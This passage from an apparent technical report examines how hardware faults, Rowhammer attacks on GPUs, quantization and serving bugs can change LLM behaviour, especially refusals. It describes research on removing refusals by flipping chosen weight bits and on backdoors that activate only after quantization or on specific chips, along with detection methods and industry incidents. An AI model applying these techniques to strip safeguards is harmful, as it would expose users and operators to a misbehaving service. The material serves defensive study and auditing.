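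The other approach is to do the same computation twice and compare every bit. This adds little computation during training, because many systems already discard activations to save memory and recompute them later. Aegis compares the two versions, and this kind of comparison caught 12 of the 18 incidents. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, also uses the recomputation as a check. The method works only if healthy hardware gives identical results both times, so it requires the same control over the order of addition as repeatable inference.

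A server answering users runs no backward pass, so it has no second copy to compare without extra computation. Huang and colleagues propose generating just the first token of each answer twice. This could catch a brief error at the point where many refusals begin, but it would miss a corrupted weight because both attempts would use the same wrong value.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
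|---|---|---|
| ECC | One flipped bit per protected word (repaired) or two (reported) | Some cases of three or more flips; all errors in arithmetic |
| Checksum of stored weights or cache | Changes since the software computed the checksum | Errors in arithmetic; changes between the check and the use |
| Checksum of a multiplication | Errors clearly larger than rounding | Weights that were already wrong; operations without a checksum |
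| Repeating a computation | Transient and irregular errors | Corrupted weights; defects that give the same wrong result twice |
| Diagnostic tests between jobs | Defects that the test inputs happen to trigger | Defects that appear only with other inputs |

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested the second method in earlier work on the shared cache. The method detected all 120 flips they injected, with no false alarms and almost no loss of speed.

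Diagnostic tests missed many faulty machines at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues ran the GPU vendor's tests on eight machines known to be faulty, and the tests identified two. All eight had passed similar screening before they entered service, so their faults were probably harder to detect than most. Zheng and colleagues found that artificial stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Their alternative, SDCHunter, reruns the exact training steps that went wrong, using two groups of machines, and looks for the first difference between their results. It has resolved 40 incidents.

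### Finding and repairing the damage

Once an operator knows that a stored weight is wrong, the simplest repair is to reload the model from a verified copy. Neither reloading nor restarting will fix a defective chip. One GPU at ByteDance passed every diagnostic test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped single bits in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, choosing bits that would do a lot of harm. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61 to 3.2 percent. With a clean copy of the model, they could compare the two models' activations layer by layer and find the corrupted weights. Replacing those weights restored the original accuracy.

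To repair the model without a clean copy, the researchers scaled the contribution of each block of layers slightly up or down and looked for the block where this changed the model's error abnormally. They then switched that block off, and accuracy recovered to 51 percent. They did not test refusals. If the disabled block helped produce refusals, the repaired model could answer questions well again but still refuse less than the original.

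## Can numerical errors be exploited on purpose to remove refusals?

Numerical errors can be exploited to remove refusals, at least in the laboratory. Researchers have removed refusals from open models by flipping a handful of chosen bits, and others have prepared models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once someone quantizes them. A person who only sends prompts can do neither. Flipping bits requires running a program on the machine that holds the model, and a prepared model does harm only if other people download and use it. No real incident of either kind appears to be publicly known.

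### How Rowhammer reached GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and pack the cells tightly, so repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charges in the next. A Rowhammer attack can use this to change data that the attacker's program has no permission to access.

Researchers have studied Rowhammer on the main memory of ordinary computers since 2014. GPU memory seemed harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes its charges more often. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory. The researchers found eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. One flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1 percent, in one case from 80 to 0.1 percent.

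That attack only ruined the models, but two later ones give the attacker access to all of the host computer's main memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which separate teams published on April 2, 2026. Both gain this access by corrupting the GPU's records of where its data is stored. They work only if the computer's IOMMU is off. This component limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier notes that it is off by default in the computer's startup settings.

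A third attack, GPUBreach, followed a day later and worked even with memory isolation on, because it also exploited flaws in Nvidia's driver software. The whole takeover took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The attacker could then steal data, alter files and tamper with AI models running on the GPU.

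ECC, which uses extra memory bits to repair one flipped bit and report two, still stopped these attacks. In August 2026 the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach published GPUThor, which ECC does not fully stop. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards with ECC off. GPUHammer had produced 16 per gigabyte on the A6000 a year earlier, so the rate on that card rose at least 4,500-fold.

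| Attack | Cards | What the attacker gained | What protected against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Corruption of another user's data | ECC |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | Cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation | Access to the host's main memory | Memory isolation or ECC |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Access to the host's main memory; full control of the host shown on the RTX 3060 | Memory isolation or ECC |
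| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | Full control of the host, even with memory isolation on | ECC |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Repeated GPU crashes with ECC on; full control of the host shown on the RTX A6000 | Nothing completely |

ECC still makes a large difference. When the group attacked one section of an A6000's memory for a day with ECC on, ECC reported 11 errors that were too large to repair and missed one, which silently corrupted data. Each reported error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the card flagged itself as defective within a day. An operator who pays any attention to the machine would notice these failures.

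### Newer memory and the vendors' advice

All of these flips occurred in GDDR6 memory. The largest models usually run on data-center GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on HBM. The GPUThor group found none on HBM or on GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, and Nvidia reported that the same attack produced none on GDDR6X or HBM2e cards.

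These negative results are weaker than they look. In 2025 the A6000 also seemed to have only a few vulnerable bits, until a better attack found far more. Lin and colleagues expected the ECC built into the memory chips of the H100 and the RTX 5090 to hide single flips, but warned that a future attack causing several flips at once might get past it. The Next Web relays a report that GPUThor's route to full control could still work on the A100 because it uses the same class of error correction. No one has shown a way to cause flips in the A100's memory, so this attack remains hypothetical.

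Nvidia's first advice, in July 2025, was to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families the advice covered, from Volta to Blackwell. On an A6000, ECC slows inference by up to 10 percent and uses 6.25 percent of the memory (3 of 48 gigabytes), so operators have some reason to leave it off. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) also points customers to ECC and lists the company's GDDR6 products, although no one has demonstrated the attack on any of them.

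Nvidia changed its position after GPUThor. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), an advisory from a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarizes the new guidance. ECC alone is no longer a complete defense, and neither is a driver update, so operators should combine ECC with memory isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. They should use data-center products where security matters most.

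Nvidia says that properly configured memory isolation can block or substantially limit GPUThor's route to the host computer. But GPUBreach bypassed memory isolation by exploiting the driver, so this protection also depends on the driver being secure. The researchers advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. The Hacker News reported in its coverage of the April attacks that the GPUBreach team knew of no protection for desktop and laptop GPUs without ECC.

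Monitoring is difficult because an attack can look like an ordinary hardware fault. A detection rule from the security firm Security Arsenal searches system logs for GPU and ECC errors, and the firm lists aging hardware, overheating and driver bugs as causes of false alarms.

The permanent fix is new hardware, because cards already in use will never have the necessary protections. According to The Next Web, the researchers say GPU memory needs either stronger error correction or defenses like those designed for DDR5, a recent type of main memory.

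### Removing refusals with chosen bits

Corrupting a model is easy, as the results with image classifiers showed, but removing its refusals while keeping it working is harder because the damage has to be selective. Researchers have shown that flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits can remove refusals from open language models with little effect on their other abilities. Across ten models, the attack succeeded on 80 to 98 percent of harmful requests. For five of them, the researchers also carried it out through Rowhammer on a GDDR6 card.

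A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has about 128 billion bits, so the 25 flipped in the deliberate attack are a minute fraction. The attack is effective because of which bits are chosen. By contrast, the random two-bit faults in Rubey and colleagues' agent experiments barely changed the average success of prompt injection. Tests with random faults therefore can't establish how a model would hold up against an attacker.

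The number format of a model's weights affects how easily an attacker can remove refusals by altering them. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) tested direct changes to the weights of three models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. With at most 25 changes, the attack succeeded on more than 80 percent of harmful requests in FP16, but on fewer than 50 percent with 8-bit integer weights and fewer than 20 percent with FP8 weights. Allowing up to 150 bit flips weakened this protection. Success was then high with both 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, though it stayed below 65 percent with FP8.

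Flipping a single bit can change an integer weight only by a limited amount, which may explain part of this, but it doesn't explain why FP8 did better than the integer formats. 8-bit quantization makes an attack harder, but operators shouldn't count on it as a defense.

Quantizing a model after tampering with it helps an attacker even less. When the attackers altered the FP16 model and then quantized it to 8 bits, their success rate changed by less than 5 percent. Quantizing to 4-bit integers lowered it by an average of 35 percent. A refusal test on the altered FP16 model would also reveal the tampering, because the model already misbehaves before quantization.

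Defenses specific to language models are at an early stage. The attack that used 5 to 25 bit flips still worked against the countermeasures it was tested on. *Rotated Robustness* proposes a way to protect a model's weights without retraining the model. Checking the weights in memory against checksums and reloading them from a verified copy helps against deliberate flips as well as accidental ones.

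### How realistic is the attack?

An attacker who wants to flip particular bits has to know the model's weights. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but outsiders don't have access to weights that a company keeps secret. Even with an open model, the attacker needs to know which version the operator runs, because a fine-tuned copy has different weights from the public original. The number format matters too. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* found that the vulnerable locations differed between formats.

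The attacker also has to run code on the same GPU, though GPUThor requires no special privileges. The attacker could be another customer who shares the card, and The Next Web notes that cloud AI services often divide one card's time between customers. On a machine with only one user, the attack could come through untrusted software that the operator installs. Saileshwar, one of the researchers, gives a downloaded game or AI model as examples. An AI agent with permission to run code on the GPU would also have the necessary access.

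The memory also has to be vulnerable. The four cards that GPUThor affects have 16 to 48 gigabytes of memory. An 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a 70-billion-weight model takes about 35 at 4 bits, so the larger cards can hold many of the open models that small companies and researchers use. The largest models would have to be split across many cards. It is unclear whether other GDDR6 cards, such as Nvidia's A10, are vulnerable. OSG lists the A10 among the GPUs in its pool but says that Nvidia has not confirmed a problem with it.

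With ECC on, flipping chosen bits in the weights looks impractical, at least for now. Double flips crash the card, and only a triple flip within the same protected chunk of memory can go undetected. The GPUThor tests with ECC off produced only two triple flips across all four cards, compared with 387 double flips. An attacker would need several triple flips, each in a particular place, and would probably crash the card many times first.

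GPUThor's more serious result is full control of a host whose GPU had ECC enabled. An attacker with that control could load a different model, change the system prompt or read every user's conversations, and so would not need to flip bits in the weights. GPUBreach had already demonstrated an attack that could rewrite anything in the GPU's memory, including all of a model's weights. The takeover of the machine therefore matters more for refusals than the numerical error that started it.

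Someone who only wants harmful answers can even more easily download a model with public weights and fine-tune away its refusals on their own machine. Attacking an operator's hardware makes sense only for someone who wants the operator's service to misbehave toward its users.

An attacker who alters the model in memory leaves the file on disk intact, so an operator who checks only the file would find nothing wrong. Checking the weights in memory is better but not sufficient, because GPUBreach also showed sabotage that leaves the weights unchanged. Altering a widely used Nvidia software library reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80 percent to roughly zero, with almost no effect on response time. Regularly running a short set of test prompts on the live service would catch that kind of damage.

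No one has reported a real attack. TechSpot wrote in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026), published two weeks after the attack became public, calls this kind of attack complex and largely theoretical. The GPUThor group planned to release its code on November 15, 2026, which would lower the skill required. Public reports may also miss successful attacks, since they leave few traces.

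### Models that misbehave only after quantization

An attacker can also prepare the model in advance, without tampering with the hardware. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can publish a language model that appears harmless at full precision but behaves maliciously once a user quantizes it. The attacker needs only to upload the model to a public site such as Hugging Face. Users who test the downloaded model, find nothing wrong and then quantize it to fit their own machine would activate the malicious behavior themselves.

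The 2024 attack worked on fairly simple quantization methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to three language models in nine GGUF formats. Quantization increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of inserting content chosen by the attacker by 85.0 points, and of refusing harmless requests by 30.1 points. *Widening the Gap* (2026) reports success with AWQ, GPTQ and further GGUF formats. Using a more complex quantization method therefore does not protect a model from the attack.

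None of these three studies removed refusals. The closest scenario made models refuse too much, and its effect was the smallest of the three in the GGUF study. There is no obvious reason why the same approach couldn't suppress refusals instead, and ordinary quantization sometimes does so by accident. But the published evidence shows only that attackers can, in general, hide behavior that appears once a model is quantized. It doesn't include a test of hiding the loss of refusals this way.

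*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in translation models, which have a different structure from chat models. In a military scenario, the prepared models never confused friend and foe in the study's tests at 16-bit precision. After quantization, they reversed the two in up to 85 percent of cases. The behavior depended on the quantization method and the model as well as the number of bits, so finding no reversals in one 4-bit build would not rule them out in another.

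The study also explains why testing a model at full precision can't guarantee that its quantized build will behave well. Rounding maps many different sets of weights to the same build. For example, a weight of 0.12 in one model and 0.11 in another may both become 0.10. Two models that behave quite differently at full precision can therefore become identical when quantized.

### Models that misbehave only on certain chips

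The type of GPU can also be the trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) prepared models that classify a chosen input correctly on one type of GPU and incorrectly on another. The weights and the input are the same, but tiny rounding differences between the chips change the result.

The group tested the attack on three image classifiers, not language models, using five Nvidia GPU setups. It succeeded more than 94 percent of the time for every pair of setups, except for one model on one pair that gave bit-identical results. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed them. The attack also worked in FP32, so higher precision, a remedy for accidental differences between GPUs, doesn't prevent deliberate ones.

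The attack's main limitation is that it works on only a few inputs, which the attacker must choose beforehand. Its success rate stayed above 50 percent with up to four inputs, but larger sets made it ineffective. Removing a language model's refusals in general would require changing its responses to a very wide range of requests. If the limit carries over to language models, an attacker could at most make a few exact prompts get a different answer on one type of chip.

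Incidental changes to the inference stack are an unreliable defense. Changing the batch size eliminated the attack's effect in some combinations of model and hardware but barely reduced it in others. Running FP32 models at mixed precision reduced the attack's success rate to 10 to 25 percent. Brief fine-tuning on clean data was far more effective. After a single training step, the attack worked in about 6 percent of cases in one model and in fewer than 1 percent in the other two.

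### Checking a model from someone else

Because quantization can change how often a model refuses, an operator who downloads a language model has to test the exact quantized build that will answer users. A large drop in refusals compared with the original model doesn't prove bad intent, since Kadadekar measured drops of more than 60 percentage points in builds that nobody had tampered with. The operator should reject such a build whether or not the drop was deliberate.

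A behavioral test can detect only the behaviors it measures, on the prompts it includes. A refusal test would not have revealed that Egashira and colleagues' models wrote insecure code, and a broad set of prompts would almost certainly miss a handful of secretly chosen inputs.

Automatic scanners for hidden behavior don't fill this gap yet. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five of them on image classifiers with ordinary backdoors, in which a pattern in the input triggers the bad behavior. At full precision, the scanners detected two of ten cases, both with the same tool. On 8-bit versions of the classifiers they detected none, although the backdoors still worked. The drop from two to zero is too small to show much about quantization, but the scanners missed too many cases even at full precision to be relied on.

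Fine-tuning was the best remedy for the chip-triggered classifiers, and it would take little compute to apply to a language model. But further training can weaken a language model's refusals, a risk that doesn't arise with classifiers, so an operator who fine-tunes would have to repeat the refusal test on the modified model.

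## Is the deployed inference stack the one that was tested?

The deployed stack often differs from the one that was tested. Large developers serve one model on several kinds of chips and keep changing the software, and other companies host open models with their own settings. Since 2025, companies have reported several failures caused by serving software that their usual tests missed. Most were ordinary software bugs, but a mismatch between two number formats contributed to at least one. The reported effects were garbled text, weaker code and leaked data, and the effect on refusals is unknown.

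### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, so each model has at least three inference stacks. The company says it holds these stacks to "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

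The first bug was a routing error, not an arithmetic one. From August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a longer context window of one million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The risk was much lower for customers who bought access to the model through Google's cloud platform, where the share of misrouted requests stayed below 0.0004 percent.

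Anthropic introduced the second bug, a misconfiguration of its TPU servers, on August 25. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's first notice about Opus 4.1, in which the company attributed the problem to an update of the inference stack and said it lasted 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the second bug. Sonnet 4 had the same problem until September 2.

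### How the most likely token disappeared

The third bug involved numerical precision. Claude chooses tokens by top-p sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of those at random. Ranking the whole vocabulary is slow, especially when the model is spread across tens of chips.

The model computed the probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into chip instructions, was allowed to convert some operations to FP32 to make them faster. As a result, two operations could identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped altogether.

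As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4017. One operation stores this maximum in BF16, where the nearest available value is 0.4023. Another operation then keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least the stored maximum. The top token's probability is below that cutoff, so the software discards it because of a rounding error of 0.0006.

Anthropic had seen this symptom before, and in December 2024 its engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token at temperature 0. On August 26, 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations,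 it returned completely wrong results and lost the most likely tokens.

So the precision mismatch explains the older symptom and the reason for the workaround, while a compiler bug did much of the damage in August. Unlike ordinary rounding that varies with the batch, a fault that deletes the top token can overturn a choice with a wide logit margin. If a model would begin its reply with "Sorry" 97 percent of the time, "I" 2 percent and "Sure" 1 percent, deleting "Sorry" raises the chance of "Sure" to 33 percent. (The example is hypothetical, and a reply that begins with "I" might still refuse.)

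Anthropic confirmed that the third bug affected a small model, Haiku 3.5. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the problem from August 26 to September 5, while McAllister writes that the company reverted the change on September 4. Opus 3 probably had the bug until September 12. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there too. The company then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more operations to FP32, which made the service slightly less efficient.

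### Why the tests missed the bugs

McAllister reports that the benchmarks and safety evaluations Anthropic was running at the time didn't detect the decline users had noticed. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still reach the right final answer. The third bug was also intermittent. The same prompt could trigger it in one request and not in the next, and its behavior changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on.

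The small share of misrouted requests must have made the fault harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator had sent the 520 AdvBench prompts through the ordinary service in mid-August, when 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. About four prompts would have been misrouted. Even if all four answers had changed from refusal to compliance, the refusal rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points, which is within the normal variation of many tests. During the worst hour, about 83 of the prompts would have been misrouted.

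Engineers also had trouble interpreting the complaints. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations staff could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production servers. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of software against a known result. The published test for the compiler bug only prints its output, so it wouldn't automatically flag a failure. Hearn has a point, because a test can check whether an operation returns the most likely token without having a language model generate text. But a unit test would have found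 the compiler bug only at a batch size and in a configuration that triggered it. It would not have caught misrouted requests, since each server may have been working as configured.

### Hardware differences at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and no single large one. When the team ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware in its fleet, some older hardware did slightly worse. A separate analysis of which users kept coming back gave this some support, and OpenAI removed the hardware. Tibo doesn't give the size of the difference or its cause, which could have been rounding, defective chips or the software on those machines. This is still a rare case of a developer directly comparing the types of hardware it deploys and acting on the result.

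Another bug was in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug pushed the model into token sequences unlike those in its training data, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. The team believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also found that a component between the user and the model had begun adding two extra newlines around the description of the available tools, but further analysis showed no effect on performance.

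One of the team's first steps was to move all OpenAI staff onto the setup that customers used. Until then, employees trying out Codex had not necessarily been using the same stack as the public. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn changes on or off, and was removing another 80. $n$ independent on-off flags allow $2^n$ configurations, so even 20 flags would allow about a million, far more than anyone could evaluate.

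### Failures that appear only under load or with long prompts

A test on a lightly loaded server can miss faults that depend on traffic. In 2026 users of GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters from coding agents. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in a standard setup. It appeared only when they imitated the live service and increased the load, and even then in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

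Zhipu runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines. The prefill machines send their key-value cache to the decoding machines. If a request ended early, the decoding side could give that request's memory to another request while the prefill side was still writing to it. In a second fault, the chip sometimes started computing with cached data before it had finished loading. The engineers fixed both faults by making each side wait for the other.

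They also found a warning sign that is easy to monitor. The service uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts those it agrees with. The model accepted very few drafted tokens when a request's cache was wrong, and almost all of them when it was stuck repeating itself. Zhipu now stops an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rises above 96 percent. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) notes that operators of large models increasingly use speculative decoding by default, so many of them already have the numbers for such a check. The check would probably miss a fault that left the text fluent.

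*GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's Workers AI service returned pieces of other customers' requests in 155 answers between August 27 and September 9, 2026. All 155 were responses to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare had given GLM-5.3 a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on its prefill machines had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the gap and assumed that SGLang, the serving engine, would reject any prompt too long for the cache.

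SGLang rejected those prompts, but internally it replaced each one with a single-token placeholder and let the request continue. The prefill machine wrote only one page of memory. The decoding machine then read all the pages reserved for the original prompt, including those the prefill machine had not written, which still held data from earlier requests. The customer received a fluent answer, based partly on someone else's text, instead of an error. This failure is much more serious than a lack of batch invariance, which only changes the rounding.

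Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked status codes and speed but not the content of the answers. Another SGLang user had reported the same bug on July 6, but as a source of nonsense output, not a data leak. Cornelißen advises operators to recheck the cache size against the context window whenever they change the weights, the quantization or how they split the model across chips. SGLang can also compare checksums of the cache before and after moving it between machines, but this option is off by default because it takes extra work, and it doesn't yet cover every type of model.

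User complaints alone do not show that the inference stack is at fault. In spring 2026 users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes this to three product changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that dropped its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to make it less wordy. Customers who used the model directly through the API were unaffected.

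| Failure | What went wrong | Role of numerical precision | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing (2025) | Requests reached servers with another configuration | None | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour |
| Claude, strange tokens (2025) | Misconfigured TPU optimization | Not specified | Three to nine days, depending on the model |
| Claude, top-k (2025) | Compiler bug dropped likely tokens | Contributed | Nine or ten days for Haiku 3.5 |
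| Codex, older hardware (2025) | Slightly worse results | Not specified | No figure given |
| Codex, sampling (2025) | Bug in enforcing an output format | None | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Cache reused or read too early | None | 3 to 5 per 10,000 requests in a load test |
| GLM-5.3 at Cloudflare (2026) | Cache contained other customers' data | None | 155 answers |

### Different hosts, different behavior

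When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model on a stack the developer doesn't control. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began receiving reports of odd benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong decoding settings. The company therefore fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own API's thinking mode. A clear gap remained between its API and a third-party service on one benchmark, and when Moonshot tested other providers, it found that such differences were widespread.

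Quantization can make the deployed stack differ from the tested one. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that the company quantizes the key-value cache to fit Kimi and GLM models into memory. Differences can also be non-numerical. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine. It mainly advises using a copy of the model with an updated chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads.

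Moonshot has published a set of six checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first confirms that a provider enforces the right decoding settings. Two others test image input, one tests tool calls, and one is a full programming test, which Moonshot has not released. The last uses problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, because long answers expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short ones can hide. Running all six in sequence took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

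The tool-call check is an updated version of an older test. An evaluator sends a provider a fixed set of conversations in which the model could either call a tool or reply in words, and compares each decision with the one from Moonshot's own API. The version in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* uses 2,000 prompts. If both services call a tool on $b$ prompts, only the official one does so on $o$ prompts and only the provider does on $v$, the agreement score, known as F1, is

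$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + o + v}$$

The score is 1 if the two services call tools on exactly the same prompts. The test separately checks whether the tool calls are in the correct format.

In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for K2 Thinking from November 15, 2025, the official API made 1,958 tool calls, Moonshot's faster "Turbo" version made 1,984, and the provider Fireworks made 1,703. All of the calls were in the correct format, so a check of the format alone would not have shown that Fireworks made 13 percent fewer calls than the official API.

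The table lists an agreement score of at least 73 percent beside the Turbo version. If the score were exactly 73 percent, the two services would have agreed on about 1,439 tool calls, with 519 made only by the official API and 545 only by Turbo. Their totals would differ by only 26, so comparing totals would hide nearly all of this disagreement, just as a net shift in refusals can hide churn. Most of the disagreement could be due to chance, because the test runs at temperature 1.0, and two runs of the same model on the same server would also disagree at that setting. A provider's score is therefore hard to interpret without a score comparing two runs of the official API.

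None of the checks in Moonshot's verifier measures refusals. The checks could still catch a badly broken stack, but quantized builds have lost most of their refusals while other measures of quality held up. A provider could therefore pass every check and still serve a model that refuses less than Moonshot's own.

### Testing whether an API serves the right model

A more general test compares the whole distribution of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed it in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). An auditor sends the same prompts several times to an API and to a trusted copy of the weights, then measures how similar the answers are. If both services run the same model in the same way, an answer from the API should resemble the trusted copy's answers as much as those resemble one another. The test statistic is

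$$d = S_{\text{API}} + S_{\text{trusted}} - 2S_{\text{between}}$$

Each $S$ is an average similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt, based on how many positions in the two texts match. The answers in each pair come from the same source in the first two terms and from different sources in the last.

If answers from the API match one another at 30 percent of positions, answers from the trusted copy at 32 percent, and answers from different sources at 31 percent, then $d$ is zero. If the last figure were only 25 percent, $d$ would be 0.12. To test whether chance could explain such a value, the auditor mixes all the answers, then repeatedly divides them at random into two sets and recalculates $d$. If the real value is larger than 95 percent of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the two services differ.

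In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. These results are more than two years old and don't describe today's providers.

The method needs no access to the provider's machines and works even when every answer is different, so it suits services that sample. But a positive result doesn't identify the cause, which might be quantization, a different template or another model, and it doesn't show that the service is less safe. A negative result doesn't rule out a fault. A test with short prompts could not have found Cloudflare's leak, and a few thousand requests would probably miss a fault that affects three in 10,000.

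### Models with no full-precision original

Some developers now publish a model only in a low-precision format. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4, and K2 Thinking stores most of its weights as 4-bit integers. Both developers simulated the 4-bit rounding during the later stages of training, so that the models could adapt to it.

Audits of quantized models usually compare them with a 16-bit original, but the public has no such original for these models. Releasing only the 4-bit weights removes one risk, because the developer can run its safety tests on the same weights that everyone downloads. The stacks can still differ, because the precision of the arithmetic depends on the chip and on each operator's settings. Without a 16-bit original, the natural baseline is the developer's own service, as in Moonshot's verifier, or a reference implementation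 the developer has published.

### What developers disclose

System cards, in which developers describe a model's safety tests, may include a warning that the deployed model may differ from the tested one. In the December 2024 card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI cautioned that the production model's exact results could vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. This warning doesn't specify which number format or chip the tests used, or how large a difference would prompt new tests.

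The technical report on the Beam model is more informative because it gives refusal rates for BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 side by side. Customers can see that the format had little net effect, at least on the developer's own stack. But such a table describes the model at only one moment. Anthropic introduced all three of its 2025 bugs into services that were already running, so even a complete description of the stack at launch would not have revealed them.

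### What rules and official guidance require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes fairly close to recommending tests of the deployed stack. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organizations to demonstrate a system's performance under conditions similar to deployment and to monitor its behavior in production. The framework is voluntary and lets each organization decide how similar the conditions must be. A developer could read it as advice about realistic users and tasks and never consider kernels or number formats.

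The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The examples include changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computation at inference. A new quantized version that refused far less often could meet this condition, but the developer might have no reason to suspect the change unless it tested refusals on that version.

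California's SB 53 requires a company that has trained a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model or a "substantially modified" version of it. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. Developers could therefore disagree about whether moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights is a substantial modification or routine engineering.

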